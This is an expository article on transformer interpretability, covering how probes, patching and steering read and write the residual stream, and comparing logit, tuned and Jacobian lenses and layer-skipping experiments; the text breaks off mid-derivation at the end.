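# Read and write layers in transformers: where information enters and leaves the residual stream

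## The residual stream and what it means to read or write at a layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a token is a word or part of one). The model keeps a vector, a list of a few hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, for each token in the text. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. It then computes its prediction from the last token's vector after the last layer.

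Researchers who can run a model themselves can pause it partway through and copy out a vector at some layer to try to work out what it encodes, or change the vector and let the model continue. Much of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, consists of doing one or the other. The choice of layer matters a great deal for both. An edit that flips the model's answer at one layer may do nothing a few layers higher, and a property that no simple classifier can find near the bottom may be easy to find in the middle. These differences arise partly from what a layer does to the vectors and which vectors it can access.

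### How a transformer updates its vectors

The model first looks up each token's starting vector in a table of embeddings. The layers, also called blocks, then process that vector in turn. Each block has an attention step and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step, which is a small feed-forward network. Attention mixes information from the current token and the ones before it into the current token's vector, using weights that it computes afresh for each text. The MLP processes each token's vector separately.

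Write $h_i^{\ell}$ for the vector at token $i$ after $\ell$ blocks, so that $h_i^0$ is the embedding. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), which leaves out normalization for brevity, a block does this:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention step and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP. In most models the MLP works on the sum $h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell}$, so its input includes what attention has just added. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, points out that the GPT-NeoX models, which include the Pythia suite, instead run both steps in parallel on $h_i^{\ell-1}$.

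Each block adds to the old vector rather than overwriting it, so the state after any block is the embedding plus everything the blocks so far have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and writes to it by adding a result back. Because the stream has many dimensions, one layer can write information to a small subspace for a much later layer to read. A single attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues developed this picture using toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, but *Talking Heads* traces channels of the same kind in two trained language models, including a three-dimensional subspace in GPT-2.

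Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another component subtracts it, and space is limited. An MLP usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the dimensions a hundred to one. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads free up space by writing the negative of what they read.

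After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one score per token, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

### Reading a state and writing one

Reading at a layer means taking the residual stream vector $h$ at that layer and feeding it to a reader, which turns it into an answer. The most common reader is a probe, a small classifier trained on vectors from many labelled texts. A linear probe learns a weight vector $w$ and a bias $b$ and scores $h$ by $w^\top h + b$. If the score separates true statements from false ones on new texts, for example, then truth is linearly decodable at that layer. Lenses turn $h$ into scores over the vocabulary, and some experiments feed $h$ directly into a second model.

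A write changes the vector and leaves the blocks above to compute from the changed version. The mildest form adds a direction:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is a vector the experimenter chooses, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. Adding $\alpha v$ to the state to change a model's behaviour is called steering. The push is the same whatever the state held before, so a model that already leans towards the desired behaviour gets pushed further.

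Patching replaces the whole state with one from another run, usually on a slightly different prompt. *The Hook System*, part of the documentation for TransformerLens, a Python library for such experiments, shows that this takes little code. The experimenter runs one prompt and caches a state, then runs the other prompt and swaps in the cached state. This transfers everything in the cached state, including information the experimenter had not considered.

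A more surgical write changes one component of the state and leaves the rest. For a direction $u$ of length one,

$$h \leftarrow h - (u^\top h)\,u + c\,u$$

removes whatever the state had along $u$ and puts the amount $c$ in its place; with $c = 0$ the write is a pure deletion. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a version with two directions, each tied to a word. The write exchanges the state's coordinates along the two and leaves untouched everything perpendicular to both.

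Later blocks change an edit by responding to it and adding their responses to the same stream. In a twelve-layer model that Oskin trained, a write made before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction at the top, while a write in the last third kept up to eight tenths. These fractions measure how well the written vector survives, not how much it matters. An early write can lose its original direction because many later components have read it and turned it into something else.

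Reading and writing in this sense also go on inside the model, down to single neurons. Each neuron in an MLP has a row of input weights $w_u$ and a column of output weights $c_u$. It measures how far the stream points along $w_u$, passes that number through a nonlinear function $\phi$, and adds the result times $c_u$:

$$\text{contribution of the neuron} = \phi(w_u \cdot z)\, c_u$$

where $z$ is the normalized stream. Nothing forces $w_u$ and $c_u$ to point the same way, and in practice they tend to point apart. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, compared the two for every neuron in models of 405 million parameters that they had trained themselves. They took the reading direction as it acts on typical inputs, normalization included. In 83.2 percent of neurons the writing direction stood more than 90 degrees away from the reading direction, against half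 at random initialization. Most of these neurons, in other words, partly cancel the very thing that set them off. A direction that serves well for detecting a property therefore need not be the direction along which the model acts on it.

### Which states can affect which

The update rule determines which states each state can depend on. The attention step in block $\ell$ computes its output at token $i$ from the states $h_j^{\ell-1}$ at token $i$ and the tokens before it. The MLP then uses only the information at token $i$. So $h_i^{\ell}$ depends on states one layer down at the same and earlier positions, which depend in turn on states two layers down at the same and earlier positions, and so on to the embeddings. Within one forward pass (one run of the text through the stack), information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and only to the same or later tokens.

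In a model with four blocks, each token has five states, from state 0 (the embedding) to state 4 (after the last block). A text of three tokens therefore gives a grid of 15 cells. Suppose an experimenter edits state 2 at token 2.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 4 | unchanged | can change | can change |
| State 3 | unchanged | can change | can change |
| State 2 | unchanged | **edited** | unchanged |
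| State 1 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| State 0 | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Token 1 comes too early to receive anything. At token 2 the edit carries up into states 3 and 4. State 2 at token 3 stays as it was, because block 2 computed it from states at level 1, and the edit did not touch those. Block 3 is the first to look at level 2, so at token 3 the change first appears in state 3. In all, 5 cells of the 15 can differ from the unedited run. In general, with $L$ blocks and $n$ tokens, an edit to state $\ell$ at token $t$ can reach

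$$(L - \ell + 1) + (n - t)(L - \ell)$$

cells. An edit to the embedding of token 1 reaches 13 of the 15. An edit to state 4 at token 2 reaches one, the edited cell itself, and the prediction at token 3 cannot change at all.

The same rule lets software generate text efficiently. To compute attention, a block derives a key and a value from each token's state, and a query from the current token's state. How well the query matches each key determines that token's weight, and the block adds the weighted sum of the values to the current token's state. Nothing about an earlier token changes as the text grows, so software can compute its keys and values once and store them in the KV cache. Inside the network, a later token can access an earlier one only through this cache. In the grid, editing state 2 at token 2 changes the entries that blocks 3 and 4 store for that token, but not those of blocks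 1 and 2.

Information at the top of the stack can return to the bottom only through an emitted token, which joins the text and whose embedding enters at state 0 of the next position. Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026), in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, calculate that a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000$, or about 17 bits, whereas the state at the top is a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. If a model computes an intermediate result high in the stack and needs it lower down, it has to write the result out as tokens or compute it again. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives the corresponding limit on depth: information takes at most $L$ steps in a single pass through $L$ layers, and further steps require emitting a token.

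The standard design has this property, but some other designs don't. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) proposes a transformer in which every layer can attend to past states from all layers, including higher ones. Tirosh and colleagues feed the model's top-ranked next-token probabilities back in alongside the chosen token. They tested this on tracking the order of five objects through a series of shuffles, a task that requires many sequential steps. An ordinary two-layer transformer, even with eight times the training, solved up to six shuffles and performed at chance from twelve on. A two-layer model with the feedback channel and 7 percent more parameters solved all lengths up to twelve, even though it had learned from states produced by the ordinary transformer that failed at twelve.

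### Present, readable and used

Researchers need different evidence to show that a piece of information is present in the state at a layer, that some reader can extract it, and that the model uses it. They often conflate these three claims.

Information about the prompt is almost guaranteed to be present in the residual stream. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, under standard random initialization and gradient training, two different prompts give different last-token states with probability one. They also compared 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions (states less than one millionth apart) at any layer of the models they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.620 at the last. They also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each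 without error from the states at all positions of one layer in GPT-2 Small.

If the state determines the prompt, it also determines everything that follows from the prompt. A reader with enough knowledge of its own could get the capital of Texas from the last-token state at layer 1, long before the model has retrieved it, by reconstructing the question and answering it. The claim that the answer is present at layer 1 would then be true but almost uninformative. Later blocks may also be unable to use a gap as small as 0.001, and the theorem does not establish whether they can.

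Whether information can be read from a layer depends on the probe, and the more powerful the probe, the less its success reveals about the model. Even a simple probe can mislead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe for parts of speech may have learned word frequency, which correlates with them. It may also have memorized the label for each word. To check for memorization, researchers use control tasks, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes. They give each word type a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe does as well on random labels as on real ones, it has memorized words rather than learned the property.

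Even if a probe passes this test, later layers may not use the information it found. Testing whether they do requires writing to the state. The usual method is to remove the probe's direction from the state and measure how much the model's performance drops.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ran a finer version of this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They started from a published linear probe for truth at layer 20, in a setting where the prompt tells the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a state into a sum of many candidate features. They ranked these features first by how well each one lined up with the probe's weights, and then by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" responded to it. The two rankings shared only about 12 percent of their top features.

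They then subtracted features from the state and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13 percent of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27 percent. Features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6 percent, and random features 1 percent. Yet the probe-only features moved the probe's score almost five times as far as the shared ones did. The gap in flipped answers narrowed in a stricter test, which took the rankings from one half of the statements and the counts from the other. There, shared features flipped 12.2 percent and probe-only features 8.5 percent. So a good part of what this probe reads has little to do with the answer, but calling that part inert would be too strong.

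A probe can succeed at a layer where activation patching has no effect, and do poorly at a layer where patching changes the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both cases in a twelve-layer vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles. The model uses patches of the image as tokens, plus an extra token, called CLS, that collects the answer. In the final layers, probes recovered the total count from the image patches containing objects more than 90 percent of the time, but patching those states did not change the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same image patches, but patching their states changed the answer. Probes could recover the count from the CLS token by the middle of the stack, but patching its state had an effect only near the top.

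Part of this follows from the architecture. Image patches attend to each other in both directions, but information moves only from earlier blocks to later ones, so after the last block nothing can read the count from an object patch. For the CLS result, Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention in the blocks after the edit keeps writing to the CLS token and so overrides the transplanted count. If they are right, a write may have no effect even when the model uses the information, because later blocks can still get it from somewhere else.

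A similar ambiguity appears in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), which compares models trained on both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, a linear probe was perfect at every layer, and writing along a single direction worked. In BAGEL's understanding pathway, the probe was at least 99.9 percent accurate at every layer, but neither writing along one direction nor removing a sixteen-dimensional subspace had a selective effect. The paper's explanation is that the information is entangled with the model's general abilities. Removing it damages other abilities too, so the experiment can't show what the information itself was for.

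### Counting layers

Results about layers also depend on where the counting starts. Tirosh and colleagues number a state by the block that has just produced it, with 0 for the embedding. Oskin gives a state the number of the block it is about to enter. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) does the same and adds a "mid" state between the attention step and the MLP. Software brings in further variety. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the list called `hidden_states` holds the output of the embeddings and then one entry per layer, so a 32-layer model returns 33 entries. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives each block two access points, `hook_in` for the stream entering it and `hook_out` for the stream leaving it, and the library counts blocks from zero. For a 32-layer model the names line up like this:

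| State | Entry in `hidden_states` | Access point in TransformerLens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | `blocks.0.hook_in` |
| After 1 block | 1 | `blocks.0.hook_out` or `blocks.1.hook_in` |
| After 20 blocks | 20 | `blocks.19.hook_out` or `blocks.20.hook_in` |
| After 21 blocks | 21 | `blocks.20.hook_out` or `blocks.21.hook_in` |
| After all 32 blocks | 32 | `blocks.31.hook_out` |

When two people report an effect "at layer 20", one may mean the state after 20 blocks and the other the state after 21. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* warns that keeping track of indexes is the biggest source of bugs in that code.

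An error of one layer hardly matters in a large model when the claim is broad, such as "the effect peaks in the middle". Researchers who compare models of different sizes use normalized depth, the layer number divided by the number of layers. One layer is just over 1 percent of the depth of an 80-layer model, but 8 percent of a 12-layer one. The error can matter a great deal when the claim is about exactly where something stops working. Editing an earlier token's state as it enters the last block can still change the prediction at a later token, because the last block's attention has yet to run. Editing that state as it leaves the block cannot change the later prediction, but a paper might describe either edit as "at the last layer".

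## Decoding the same vector at every layer

A lens turns the residual stream vector at any layer into a ranked list of words, so a researcher can follow one token through the layers and see which words rank highest at each. The common lenses all end with the model's own unembedding matrix $W_U$, but they differ in how they transform the vector beforehand, which changes the layer at which a given word first appears.

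### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The simplest lens skips the remaining blocks altogether. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 and called it the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020):

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the state after block $\ell$, and norm is the normalization the model applies just before unembedding. The output is the prediction the model would make if every block above $\ell$ added nothing. The method needs no training, and it works well near the top, where few additions remain. At lower layers it often gives meaningless fragments. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that this happens because each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$.

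The tuned lens tries to fix this by learning a translation for each layer. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In GPT-Neo-2.7B its top words made no sense before layer 21. The remedy is to keep the model frozen and train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias vector $b_\ell$ for each block:

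$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Training adjusts the tuned lens so that its readout at each layer matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. Its predictions tend to move smoothly towards the final one, layer by layer, and they were more accurate than the logit lens's in models of up to 20 billion parameters.

The tuned lens has a weakness because it is trained to guess the model's final prediction. Its map is rewarded for producing the right word whether or not the state at that layer has reached it yet. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues at Anthropic) reports that in the lowest third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the matrix $A_\ell$ had almost no effect, and with the bias removed, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readout as the logit lens.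 The bias is the same for every text, so the better predictions at those layers don't come from what the state contains. At higher layers, the tuned lens tended to jump ahead to the model's output. On a prompt containing the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, for example, it showed little besides the next letter of the sequence.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find what a small change to the residual stream state would make the model more likely to say, now or later in the text.

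Start with one prompt and one state $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Add a small vector $\delta$ and let the model continue. The top-layer states at token $t$ and at later tokens $t'$ then shift. For a small enough $\delta$, the shift is close to linear:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

The fraction is the Jacobian, a square matrix with one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. The entry in row $i$ and column $k$ gives the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the top-layer state changes with coordinate $k$ of the lower one. This matrix is different for every prompt and every pair of tokens, so the next step is to average it:

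$$J_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\sum_{t}\sum_{t'\ge t}\frac{\partial h^{(p)}_{L,t'}}{\partial h^{(p)}_{\ell,t}}$$

Here $p$ runs over the prompts, and $N$ is the number of Jacobians in the sum. Gurnee and colleagues used a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. Each prompt has $128 \times 129 / 2 = 8{,}256$ pairs of a source token and an equal or later target token, so the average covers about 8 million Jacobians. The code sums one coordinate of the top-layer state over all tokens and backpropagates from that sum, which gives the matching row of the matrix for every source token at once, without computing each Jacobian separately. Each prompt therefore needs as many backward passes as the stream has dimensions. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which applies the lens to Mamba models, defines the lens with this sum over targets.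 If all pairs count equally, a sum differs from an average only by a constant factor, which the normalization step cancels.

The result is one fixed matrix per layer, which stands in for all the blocks above:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, the average stops at the state before the last block, because including that block sometimes added noise to the readouts.

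Averaging matters because a single prompt's Jacobian mixes what a state generally disposes the model to say with effects specific to that prompt. Suppose that pushing a state in some direction raises the later score of "Paris" by 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 in three prompts, and changes the score of "the" by +2, −1 and −1. The first prompt alone would suggest that the direction mostly means "the". Over all three, the effect on "Paris" averages 0.8 and the effect on "the" averages zero. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists whom Anthropic invited to respond to the work, call averaging the "conceptual heart of the method" in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). In Anthropic's tests, a lens averaged over only ten prompts beat the logit and tuned lenses, and using up to a thousand brought modest gains.

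The method averages effects on the top-layer state before applying the normalization and $W_U$. *REVEAL* (2026) points out that averaging the effects on the word scores directly would give a different result, because the derivative of the normalization step depends on the context.

### Why a derivative and not a regression

A fitted linear map and an averaged derivative are both linear approximations to the upper blocks, yet the derivative shows intermediate steps that the fitted map skips. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, suggests a reason in his part of the commentary. A regression from states about basketball to final states captures everything that tends to follow when a model represents basketball, including results that the upper blocks have not yet computed. The derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too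 small to trigger those further computations.

The two are closer than this makes them sound. Write $z$ for the top-layer state. If $h$ followed a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and $z$ depended on $h$ alone, a result called Stein's lemma would give

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial z}{\partial h}\right] = \text{Cov}(z,h)\,\Sigma^{-1}$$

The right-hand side is the matrix that a least-squares regression of $z$ on $h$ would give. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses this kind of argument to connect the J-lens to the best linear readout, and works out how much nonlinearity and non-Gaussian activations make the two differ. It also finds that most of the averaged effect comes from short distances and a few positions. The J-lens and the best linear readout also differ because the top-layer state depends on the states of other tokens, which are correlated with $h$. A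 regression attributes the effects of those states to $h$, whereas the derivative holds them fixed.

The lenses perform very differently in practice. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a known word that is neither in the prompt nor in the output, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. The J-lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, though its margin over the logit lens was modest on two of them. The tuned lens came last. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network.

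Nanda noticed that much of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens depends on the later tokens. Variants that measure the effect on just one token did only slightly better than the logit lens. According to Nanda, the Anthropic team replied that even these variants looked better to them than the logit lens in the earlier layers. The tests would hide this because they count a word as found if it appears at any layer, and intermediate words often remain in the late layers, where the logit lens also works.

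### What appears at which depth

Gurnee and colleagues report most of their results for Sonnet 4.5, at 25 evenly spaced layers that they renumber from 0 to 100. In one example, they prompt the model with "Count to five and introspect deeply", and its output only counts to five. When the J-lens is applied to the model's states during the count, it lists "counting" and later "halfway" and "done", though neither of the last two appears in the prompt or the output. It also lists "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" near the top. In the last few layers, the next token of the count replaces these words.

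In a stricter example, the model has to work out $3^2-2$ while copying a sentence about an old painting. At a token in the middle of the word "crookedly", the readout goes from "arithmetic" and "math" in lower layers to "nine", then "seven", and finally "edly", the rest of the word the model is copying. Here the researchers knew in advance that the intermediate result should be "nine", and it appeared where expected, before the answer "seven".

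In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise. To find where the middle band starts and ends, Gurnee and colleagues first compared the layers' sets of word directions. Each layer has one direction per vocabulary token (the rows of $W_U J_\ell$), and they checked whether tokens whose directions are similar at one layer are also similar at another. The layers fell into an early block, a long middle block and a short late one. They then tracked four statistics of the lens:

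| Measure | Early layers | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top words include the model's next token | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
| How far a few words stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | near zero | high | falls |
| How often the same top word persists across nearby tokens | near chance | highest | falls back towards chance |
| Share of the stream's dimensions that the word directions span | small | most of the stream | rises again |

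By all four measures, the band starts at about layer 38 on the 100-point scale and ends at about layer 92. A fifth measure, the number of word directions needed to describe a state better than random directions would, is near zero in the early layers and levels off at around 25 in the band. Even in the band, the lens's word directions account for at most 10 percent of the state's variance.

The numbers for the edges are approximate. With 25 sampled layers, neighbouring readings are about four points apart, which Gurnee and colleagues say makes the boundaries look sharper than they are. In some models the change is more gradual. They also admit that they chose the upper edge partly after the fact and have no principled definition of what separates an intermediate thought from a representation of the coming output.

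More seriously, every one of these measures comes from the J-lens itself. If the lens simply fails in the early layers, the band would appear to start wherever the lens begins to work. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues ran a test that does not need the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and in place of a country's embedding they put a blend of two countries, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. At each layer they measured how far the resulting state $h(\alpha)$ lay along the line from the state for pure $B$ to the state for pure $A$:

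$$s(\alpha) = \frac{(h(\alpha)-h(0))\cdot(h(1)-h(0))}{\|h(1)-h(0)\|^2}$$

This quantity is 0 for pure $B$ and 1 for pure $A$ by construction. In the early layers, it rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them, as if these layers represented only one country at a time. The test covered sixteen pairs of countries, with forty sentences per pair.

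This experiment came out of the outside review. In an early draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the evidence did not show all-or-nothing entry, which their theory of consciousness predicts, and proposed feeding the model inputs of graded strength. They also thought 25 concepts at once was too many to resemble human working memory. Further tests by Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the 25 included many words for the same idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were in the lens's top 25 anywhere in the band, and only one or two were at any single layer, so a researcher who reads one layer would miss most of them.

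The blending test shows that something in the model changes near layer 38. It does not show that the layers below lack content the model could put into words, and Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open. The early layers may be doing something else, such as parsing, or they may hold such content in a form that an averaged map to the distant top layer cannot pick up. Some evidence supports the second possibility. In the blending test, unmixed country names began to appear in the readout after only a few layers. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, found the same in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google, where the J-lens ranks a country first or second at its own token from layer 1 on. *U-Space* (2026) describes a newer variant, the R-Lens, which reduces the error that builds up in the backward pass and gives cleaner readouts in earlier layers.

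However, a poor readout does not necessarily mean the lens is flawed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) argues that the J-lens's failures can carry information about the architecture, because the lens comes from the model's own derivatives and not from a fit.

Nanda accepts the central claim that models keep intermediate results in a space the J-lens can partly reach, and he and two students replicated the core results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is less sure about the finer structural claims, including the layer band, and suspects some won't carry over to other models. *U-Space* already relies on the layer band, following Gurnee and colleagues in fixing its reading layer at two-thirds of the depth in all its models.

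### What the J-lens leaves out

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it has no single label for a concept that spans several tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words that the reader has to combine. Nanda gives the example of a model that splits numbers into digits, which very likely has a direction for twenty-two but no single token for it.

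Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word without using it. They then averaged the model's states at the end of those passages and adjusted the averages to pick out what was distinctive about each word. The template lens does find "blackmail" and "photosynthesis". But like the tuned lens, it sometimes jumps to the final answer too early, because both learn from what comes next rather than from the effect of changing the model's state.

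The list of words also has no grammar, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three are related, or whether the model has linked them at all. Some readouts make no sense to anyone. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content that people fail to recognize.

Words can also appear merely because they are related to something else. When Sonnet 4.5 had read only "shark", the first word in a list, the readout already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". Nanda expects many false positives as well as misses, and recommends the lens more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Anyone looking for a particular word therefore needs to know how often an equally plausible wrong word would appear.

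### Answers that appear before the reasoning

Zahedi and colleagues built that control into a study of step-by-step reasoning, in which a chat model writes out its steps before answering. The states at the question cannot contain anything from the steps the model writes later, so if a lens decodes the final answer from those states, the answer comes from the question alone.

One example question says that the Sydney Opera House is in a country and asks for that country's capital. At the question mark, before the model has written "Australia", the J-lens ranks "Canberra" first from layer 25 of 34, and the logit lens does so from layer 27. The example uses a landmark outside the capital to rule out the possibility that the lens is only picking up the landmark's own city.

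They then gave Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions, 100 each of four types, and kept the 258 that it answered correctly. An answer counted as readable if a lens ranked it first at any layer of any token before the reasoning began. For comparison, they applied the same rule to a plausible wrong answer, such as another capital. If there were several plausible wrong answers, they used the one the lens ranked highest.

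| Type of question | Correct answers | Readable early, logit lens | Readable early, J-lens | Wrong answer readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval: one fact | 80 | 89% | 92% | at most 5% |
| Multi-hop: two facts about a celebrity's birth country | 44 | 39% | 43% | at most 5% |
| Serial: deduction and state tracking | 73 | 53% | 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering: arranging objects from clues | 61 | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

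In the first three rows, the gap between right and wrong answers is wide enough to show that the lenses pick up more than the kind of word the question calls for. In the ordering puzzles, however, the correct object came up less often than a wrong one from the same puzzle. The model seems to find the answer to these puzzles only as it writes the steps. The differences between the lenses are much less certain. In the multi-hop row, for example, four percentage points amount to two questions.

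Zahedi and colleagues did not edit any states in this part of the study, so it cannot establish that the written reasoning plays no part in producing the answer whenever the answer is readable early. The early answer may be a first guess that the model then does not use, or that it checks against the steps it writes. The researchers identify the missing experiment, which is to replace the early answer with another one and see whether the reasoning changes, only the final answer changes, or neither does.

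The architecture limits how later tokens can use such an early answer. The J-lens first showed the answer at a median layer of 24 for every type of question except ordering. If the answer really is absent before then, later tokens can read it from the question's tokens only in blocks 25 to 34, so their lower blocks have to work without it.

### "First readable" and "first computed"

The layer at which a word first becomes readable depends heavily on the lens. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face's community pages, shows this with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has" and the base version of the same Gemma model. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and is the top word from 22 to 24, and by layer 25 the list shows "legs" and "claws" instead. Both lenses decode the same vectors. Someone using the logit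 lens at layer 24 would think the model had not yet identified the spider, although that is the last layer at which the J-lens ranks "spiders" first.

The size of the shift varies. It was only one or two layers for the early answers in the reasoning study, but for the bridge entity in questions about U.S. state capitals, Zahedi and colleagues report a median of layer 7 with the J-lens and layer 22 with the logit lens. The measured layer also depends on the rank cut-off. In their Dallas example, "Texas" is among the J-lens's top five words at the city token from layer 6 but does not become the top word until layer 28.

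A lens can also miss a word that is in the stream. In one prompt from Zahedi and colleagues, the text includes the word "comfortable", so its identity is in the stream from the embedding onwards. At that word's own token, the J-lens shows formatting symbols through layer 12 and does not rank "comfortable" among its top five until layer 23. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A country's name has much the same effect in every context, so its effect survives the average, whereas a word with many senses has effects that partly cancel. In their data, words with more dictionary senses did rank worse at layer 4, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.71 in two sets of words.

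When a lens first decodes information at a late layer, the information may still have arrived earlier. Decoding it at an early layer is better evidence that it arrived early, but only if the lens didn't supply the answer itself. The tuned lens, for example, can show the answer early because it has learned which answers usually follow. The J-lens is less open to this objection because it isn't trained to predict anything, though as a single matrix it can still bring up related words.

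The order in which words appear under one lens is more trustworthy than the layer numbers, at least for words of the same kind. When Claude Opus 4.5 works out $(4+17)\times 2+7$, the J-lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. A lens that was several layers late for all three numbers would still show them in the right order. Nanda found the arithmetic results especially convincing, partly because directions that Gurnee and colleagues obtained without the J-lens, from differences between average activations, worked in the same bands of layers. But the order is unreliable for words that the lens handles differently. For example, a country readable at layer 1 and an adjective readable at layer 23 may both have been in the prompt.

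## Removing and reordering whole layers

A lens turns a state into words, but it doesn't show how much the model depends on any one layer. Researchers test this by skipping a layer, or swapping two neighbouring layers, and measuring how much the predictions change. In most of the stack, either change has surprisingly little effect, given that each layer was trained to work on the output of the layer below.

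### Skipping and swapping

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) covers sixteen models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi families. Its main results on deleting and swapping layers come from the eight GPT-2 and Pythia models. To delete a layer, Lad, Lee and colleagues passed the residual stream around it unchanged. To swap two adjacent layers, they ran layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$. They did not retrain the models afterwards.

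They then checked how often the top-ranked next token stayed the same, and how far the whole distribution moved. For the second they used the KL divergence between the original probabilities $p$ and the new ones $q$:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero if an edit leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If the model gives two words probabilities of 90 and 10 percent, an edit that shifts them to 80 and 20 produces a divergence of about 0.04, and one that shifts them to 4 and 96 produces a divergence of about 2.6.

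With one layer deleted or two swapped, the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. That range can't include the first layer, because deleting it or swapping it with the second ruined every model's predictions. The models spread their probability thinly over many tokens instead of settling on one wrong one. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle layers, deleting one did little harm and swapping two did even less.

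A short calculation shows why swapping is milder. Let $x$ stand for the states of all tokens together, and let $f$ and $g$ be what two neighbouring blocks add. In the normal order the result is $x + f(x) + g(x+f(x))$. Write $J_f$ and $J_g$ for the Jacobians of the two blocks. To a first approximation, the two edits change the result by

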